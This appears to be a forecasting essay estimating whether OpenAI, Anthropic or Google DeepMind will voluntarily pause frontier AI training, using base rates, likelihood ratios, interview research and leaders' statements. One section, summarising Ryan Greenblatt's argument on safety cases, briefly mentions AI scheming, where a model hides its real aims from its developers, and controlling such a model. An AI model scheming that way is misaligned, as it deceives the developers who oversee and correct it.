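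The forecast depends heavily on how long a pause must last to count. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind together account for about twelve company-years since the start of 2023. In two of those (17 per cent), OpenAI's 2026 and Anthropic's 2026, the company is publicly known to have paused or delayed its most advanced training for safety reasons. None of the twelve had a known pause of 90 days or more. Laplace's rule, a common fix for a count of zero, adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure, which gives 1 in 14, or 7 per cent.

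Even these figures depend on which years a forecaster counts. Both pauses came after the July 2026 breach, so a forecaster would have found none in the years before 2026, but would have found them at two of the three companies in 2026 alone. The twelve company-years are also far from independent, because the companies watch each other and face the same news.

On the forecasting site Metaculus, jleibowich and will_aldred (2023) asked in *Will the listed AI companies/labs pause any of their models* whether Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind would pause a model before 2025 because they detected dangerous capabilities. The answer was no for all three. A related question was whether any of them would announce, before 2026, a pause of all training runs above a certain size. By about October 2025, forecasters put the probability at 0.1 per cent.

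The forecasters were right to expect no pause, but anyone who kept the 0.1 per cent estimate for 2026 would have been surprised. The first question also mixes two uncertainties, whether a company finds something alarming and whether it pauses if it does. A better question would be whether a company pauses within 30 days of reporting a dangerous result, and it would apply only if the company reported one. The wording also affects which pauses count. OpenAI's summer pause might have counted as a response to dangerous capabilities, but Anthropic's November delay probably would not, since Amodei said the company was raising its standards and had not had an incident.

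### Who decides, and what a long pause would cost

There have been no long voluntary pauses to count, so a forecaster has to reason from incentives. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, did this in early 2025 when he considered whether companies would produce high-assurance safety cases, which are structured, auditable arguments that an AI system is very unlikely to cause an existential catastrophe. By "very unlikely" he meant a risk of roughly 0.25 per cent over a company's lifetime. He thought companies had less than a 20 per cent chance of producing such safety cases if, within four years, they built AI that outperforms top human experts at almost all intellectual work.

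One obstacle was securing the model's weights against the most capable states. Another was the risk of scheming, in which an AI hides its real aims from its developers. Greenblatt thought that even if all the available evidence turned out well, he might still put the chance of scheming at 3 per cent. The company would then have to cut the risk another twelvefold, by finding new evidence or by showing that it could control a scheming model.

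Greenblatt did not expect a company to pause if it failed to make the case, because the pause would probably last many years and end its chances as a serious competitor. Its leaders would also tend to think that they were more careful than their rivals and could reduce the danger by staying ahead. Greenblatt partly agreed, and thought that in many circumstances a more responsible company should not pause. He expected companies to continue even if they believed they were imposing a 5 per cent existential risk each year, though he thought some might stop if the risk persistently seemed to be above 50 per cent.

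Someone more optimistic than Greenblatt about detecting scheming could reject his technical argument and still forecast no long pause, because a company that can make the safety case has no need to stop. The more important question for a forecaster is whether leaders would give up their position if they failed to make the safety case. The pauses of 2026 provide little evidence on this because they lasted only weeks. But one of Greenblatt's supporting observations, that few companies had officially said slowing down for safety might ever be good, is out of date. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) describes how the four biggest AI labs endorsed a slower pace within nine hours on 12 September 2026.

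The list of people who decide should include those who could reverse the decision. *Workable Plans Will Involve Telling AI Companies “No”*, an essay on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that if Altman tried to shut OpenAI down, the company and Microsoft would oppose him and might well replace him. The essay calls for governments to halt the race and expresses little trust in any of the companies, but its argument is plausible because OpenAI's staff and investors overturned a board decision in 2023. The argument applies much less to a two-week pause, which Altman has carried out.

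A forecaster should not count the same pressure twice. The 7 per cent figure comes from companies that had investors and close rivals, so the presence of investors and rivals is no reason to lower it. A larger debt or a closer competitor than usual might justify lowering it.

### The arithmetic

If 100 of 1,000 leaders in the same position would pause, the starting estimate is 10 per cent. If, as in the earlier example, 90 per cent of those 100 say beforehand that they would pause, 90 leaders predict their own behaviour correctly. If 60 per cent of the other 900 say the same, 540 predict it wrongly. So of the 630 leaders who say they would pause, 90 will, or about 14 per cent.

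The quickest way to use the likelihood ratio, which is 1.5 here, is with odds:

odds after the evidence = odds before × likelihood ratio

A 10 per cent chance is odds of 1 to 9. Multiplying by 1.5 gives 1.5 to 9, which is again about 14 per cent.

Now suppose the evidence is a sacrifice, such as holding back a product while a competitor launches. Suppose also that half of the leaders who would pause have done something like this, compared with a tenth of those who would not. The ratio is 5, the odds become 5 to 9, and the estimate rises to about 36 per cent.

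All of these inputs are illustrative, as nobody has measured them for AI leaders. The table shows how much the answer depends on them.

| Starting estimate | After a statement (ratio 1.5) | After a costly act (ratio 5) |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 3% | 9% |
| 10% | 14% | 36% |
| 30% | 39% | 68% |

A forecaster who is unsure whether the base rate is 2 or 30 per cent will learn more from an afternoon spent researching it than from another interview with the leader. For acts that require a sacrifice, it is most important to estimate carefully what share of leaders who are unwilling to pause would do the same thing. If that share is 20 per cent instead of 10, the ratio falls to 2.5 and the estimate falls from 36 to 22 per cent. If it is 5 per cent, the estimate rises to 53 per cent.

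When most leaders say they would pause, a leader's silence is also evidence. In the example, 10 of the 100 leaders who would pause stay silent, as do 360 of the 900 who would not. A silent leader therefore has a 10 in 370 chance of pausing, or under 3 per cent. Silence lowers the estimate by much more than the statement raised it, though in practice a leader may be silent because a lawyer advised it or because no one asked.

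As with the Seoul pledge, a statement is also weaker evidence when many leaders have made it. Amodei published his September essay before he could know how his rivals would respond. Altman and Musk had already backed it by the time Hassabis wrote that the "direction is correct", as Hindustan Times' *After Musk and Altman, Google DeepMind founder backs Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026) reported. Agreeing was easy by then, so a forecaster should give Hassabis's agreement a ratio only a little above 1.

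Multiplying the ratios for a statement and a costly act gives odds of 7.5 to 9, or 45 per cent. This is correct only if leaders who act are no more likely than the others to make the statement, both among those who would pause and among those who would not. In reality, a cautious staff or a wish to look responsible can produce both the act and the statement. If the statement adds nothing once the act is known, the answer stays at 36 per cent, so a sensible estimate lies between 36 and 45 per cent.

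A past act is better evidence about a future one when both require a similar sacrifice. Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* that Anthropic delayed its next model and moved more than 100 staff to safety work. That is good evidence that the company would delay a model by six weeks again. It is weaker evidence that the company would pause for a year, so a likelihood ratio of 2 seems more reasonable than 5, and would raise a 10 per cent estimate to 18 per cent.

 

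### Asking about the past

Employers face a similar problem when they interview strangers, and psychologists have studied two kinds of question they can ask. A situational question describes a dilemma and asks what the applicant would do. In an example by Gary Latham and colleagues, the applicant's spouse and two teenage children are ill, nobody else can look after them, and the applicant's shift starts in three hours. A past-behaviour question asks what the applicant did the last time something similar happened.

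Job applicants' answers about what they would do predict their later performance, but less well than their answers about what they have done. *Asking applicants what they would do versus what they did do* (Taylor and Small, 2002) pooled research on both kinds of question. In interviews where the interviewers scored answers against written examples, the average correlation with job performance, after statistical corrections, was 0.63 for questions about past behaviour and 0.47 for questions about what applicants would do.

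The gap seems to grow as jobs become more complex. Allen Huffcutt and colleagues (2004) pooled 54 studies with 5,536 people and found that situational questions predicted performance less well in highly complex jobs than in simpler ones, while past-behaviour questions predicted it about equally well in both. An earlier pair of studies by Huffcutt and others, on military officers and district managers, also found that questions about the past predicted performance better. Running an AI company is more like those jobs than like the shift work in Latham's example. But the studies mostly measure performance by supervisors' ratings of ordinary work, and a manager who is rated highly could still make the wrong decision in a once-in-a-lifetime crisis.

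An interviewer could use both lessons. Unlike Latham's question, "Would you pause if your model were dangerous?" has an obvious right answer. A better hypothetical would be "Your tests are ambiguous, a competitor launches on Tuesday and half your staff want to go first. What do you do on Monday?" It would be better still to ask when the leader last delayed a launch, who objected, and how much business the delay lost. The interviewer will probably have plenty of occasions to ask about. Helen Toner, the former OpenAI director, told Pillay (2025), in *The ‘Oppenheimer Moment’ That Looms Over Today’s AI Leaders*, that AI teams had several times had to skip steps to beat a competitor to launch.

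### Asking other people

Colleagues may predict a leader's behavior better than the leader does. Tara MacDonald and Michael Ross (1999) asked students, their roommates and their parents how long the students' romantic relationships would last. The students were more confident and more optimistic, but their forecasts tended to be less accurate. Yet their ratings of the relationship's quality were a good guide to whether it would survive, so they had useful information but made poor use of it in their forecasts.

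If leaders are similar, a forecaster should ask them for the facts but not for the prediction. Leaders know who can overrule them, which contracts a pause would breach and how tired the senior staff are. The forecaster can then ask people who have worked with a leader how that leader behaved when a promise became inconvenient, preferably in private and after those people have left the lab.

In one public judgement of this kind, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* calls Hassabis the only head of a leading lab whom its authors had seen consistently keep his word. They hold this view with low confidence, and add that other people were frightened enough of Hassabis to start rival AI companies. Their dealings with him presumably involved much smaller matters than a pause, so their judgement should raise an estimate only slightly. Insiders can also misjudge their own company, as Google's managers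 did when they assured Turner that its leaders would refuse the Pentagon's terms.

### Simulation games

In a simulation game, people play the leaders and make their choices. Some evidence suggests this predicts decisions better than thinking about the leaders does. In *Forecasting decisions in conflict situations* (2002), Kesten Green described six real conflicts to people who did not know how they had ended. Participants who gave their opinion chose the right outcome 28 per cent of the time, and game theorists did so 37 per cent of the time. When groups acted out the roles, 64 per cent of the role-plays ended as the real conflict had. Six conflicts is a very small sample, and none involved a technology that might kill everyone. But the role-players did much better than people who only read the description, even though they had nothing at stake, so perhaps the interaction between the parties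 matters more than how strongly each player feels.

Intelligence Rising is a game of this kind about AI, in which players act as companies and governments. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024), by Ross Gruetzemacher, Shahar Avin and colleagues, draws on what facilitators saw in 43 games over four years. Races between the players were destabilising. Players did reach international agreements but often struggled to make them robust, and unexpected crises could change the course of a game.

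A forecaster should not turn those games into a base rate. The designers decide how dangerous the technology is and how much a lab loses by pausing, and the players have no company or fortune at stake. Players who came to learn about AI risk may behave more carefully than executives, or more recklessly because it is only a game. The games are more useful for finding steps that a forecaster has left out, such as a theft of model weights that makes a pause look pointless. If real executives played, their choices would be slightly better evidence than their interviews, because they would have had to respond to an opponent.

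### OpenAI's promise to assist a rival

OpenAI's 2018 Charter was still on its website in August 2026. In it, OpenAI promises to "stop competing with and start assisting" another project if that project shares its values, takes safety seriously and "comes close to building AGI before we do". The Charter leaves the details to case-by-case agreements, but says a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

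Outsiders would struggle to tell whether this has happened. The Charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". After OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, its president, Greg Brockman, said that the AGI era had begun. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, disagreed and doubted that Astra met OpenAI's definition, according to 凤凰网's *DeepMind联合创始人警告：AI能力不能跑在安全前面* (2026). If Brockman is right, OpenAI can say that it built AGI first, and no rival can trigger the promise. If Legg is right, the promise could still apply, but OpenAI would decide whether a rival was close enough and shared its values.

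One checkable event is that, before 2029, OpenAI stops training its own frontier models and gives a rival's AGI project substantial staff or computing power. No leading AI company is known to have done this for safety reasons, so a forecaster might start at 1 per cent. OpenAI made its promise in 2018, when it was much smaller, so the promise might multiply the odds by only 1.5. But OpenAI left it out of its April 2026 principles, and a company that means to honour the promise is perhaps half as likely to do that as one that doesn't. This halves the odds, which leaves a probability of about 0.75 per cent.

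Altman's convictions support the same prediction. Euronews quotes him comparing AGI to a "ring of power" and saying that the solution is to share the technology broadly so that nobody has the ring. If he believes this, he has a principled reason not to help a single project finish first. Smaller kinds of help, such as sharing safety research, are far more likely, and OpenAI might describe them as keeping the promise. The forecaster should decide beforehand whether to count them as keeping it.

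### Hassabis on pausing near AGI

In March 2022, an interviewer asked Hassabis whether DeepMind had a responsibility to pause at any point. "Potentially," he replied, in a transcript published as *DeepMind*. He said that as AI approached a "gray zone" before AGI, "the best thing to do might be to pause" the push for performance so that the world's best scientists could analyse the systems and perhaps prove things about them mathematically.

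Hassabis's more recent wording leaves the decision to others. His July 2026 paper, *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, proposed an American-led body to test advanced models. Its powers could grow to include "coordinating a slowdown in development among the Frontier Labs if deemed necessary". He did not say who would deem it necessary, or what Google DeepMind would do if the body were never created.

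Hassabis also has less control than he had in 2022. Even then, readers of the old transcript questioned how much power he had, and one argued that Google would ignore DeepMind's safety committee once serious money was at stake. In August 2026, he stepped down as chief executive to become chairman of Google DeepMind and chief scientist of its parent company (Nolan, 2026, *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*). Koray Kavukcuoglu now oversees the Gemini models and reports to Sundar Pichai. A forecast of a pause at Google DeepMind should therefore depend mainly on what Pichai and Kavukcuoglu are likely to do, and treat Hassabis as an influential adviser.

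A forecaster can estimate the chance of a joint slowdown before 2029 by multiplying several guesses. Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance that a body with the power to coordinate a slowdown exists by then, a 25 per cent chance that it calls for one if it exists, and an 80 per cent chance that Google complies if it does. The product is 4 per cent. Hassabis's statements bear mostly on the last figure, and raising that to 100 per cent would increase the product only to 5 per cent.

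There is a little evidence that Google DeepMind would not pause on its own. Hassabis told staff in August that he believes AGI is close, which sounds like the gray zone he described, yet in the same note he praised the company's progress on new models. He may think the gray zone still lies ahead. He also said only that a pause might be best, so he has not broken a promise.

### Amodei on stopping

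Amodei's sentence, "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop", needs one forecast of whether Anthropic will change its belief and another of whether it will stop. The event to forecast might be that, before 2029, Anthropic says it has come to believe differently and trains no new frontier model for at least a year.

In the second forecast, a leader who really believed this would have a much stronger reason to stop than one with a worrying test result, so a starting estimate of 30 per cent seems fair. Applying likelihood ratios of 1.5 for the statement and 2 for Anthropic's record of smaller sacrifices raises the estimate to 56 per cent. Multiplying the two ratios is generous, because the evidence overlaps. If there is a 3 per cent chance that the leaders reach that belief in time, the chance that they reach it and stop is 3 per cent of 56 per cent, or about 1.7 per cent.

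Whether Amodei is sincere therefore matters less than it seems. Even if he were certain to stop, the total would be 3 per cent, mainly because the leaders are unlikely to change their minds by then. Amodei's view of China would also make a long stop less likely. In a passage quoted by StanislavKrym, he says American models are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones, so a year without training could erase the lead.

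Greenblatt recommends writing down in advance what evidence would change one's mind, to avoid getting used to each small step. For this forecast, one could plan to multiply the odds that Anthropic would stop by 3 if it extends its delay beyond March 2027 while a competitor releases a stronger model. That would raise the chance that it would stop from 56 to 79 per cent, but the chance of the whole event only to 2.4 per cent. One could also plan to raise the chance of the belief from 3 to 15 per cent if a Risk Report describes the danger as high and states that no known method would reduce it. The chance of the whole event would then rise to over 8 per cent. A forecaster with limited time should read the Risk Reports before the interviews.

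### Whether distrust proves itself right

Publishing low estimates could do harm by making leaders more likely to break their promises. A leader keeps a promise partly because other people expect her to and would object if she didn't. In the earlier worked example, the leader kept her promise only if the penalty for breaking it was above 10. Suppose the penalty is 16, because employees would resign and journalists would write about it. If forecasters persuade everyone that such promises are worthless, fewer people will join the lab because of the promise, and fewer will be outraged if she breaks it. The penalty then falls to 8, and she continues training, as the forecasters predicted.

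This could well happen, especially among employees, whose anger depends on what they expected when they joined. But people can expect someone to break a promise and still punish them for it. Voters in most countries doubt that politicians try to keep their promises, yet voters in experiments by Thomson and Schneider punished politicians who broke clear ones. Too much trust can also do harm, because legislators who are sure that a company will stop on its own have less reason to require it to.

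The risk is greater between rivals. If each company reads that the others have a 10 per cent chance of pausing, each has less reason to pause first, and a joint slowdown may fail even though all of them wanted it. A forecaster can reduce this risk by giving two probabilities, perhaps 10 per cent if each company has to take its rivals' word and 40 per cent if evaluators inside every company can confirm that it has paused. The difference gives the companies a reason to let the evaluators in.
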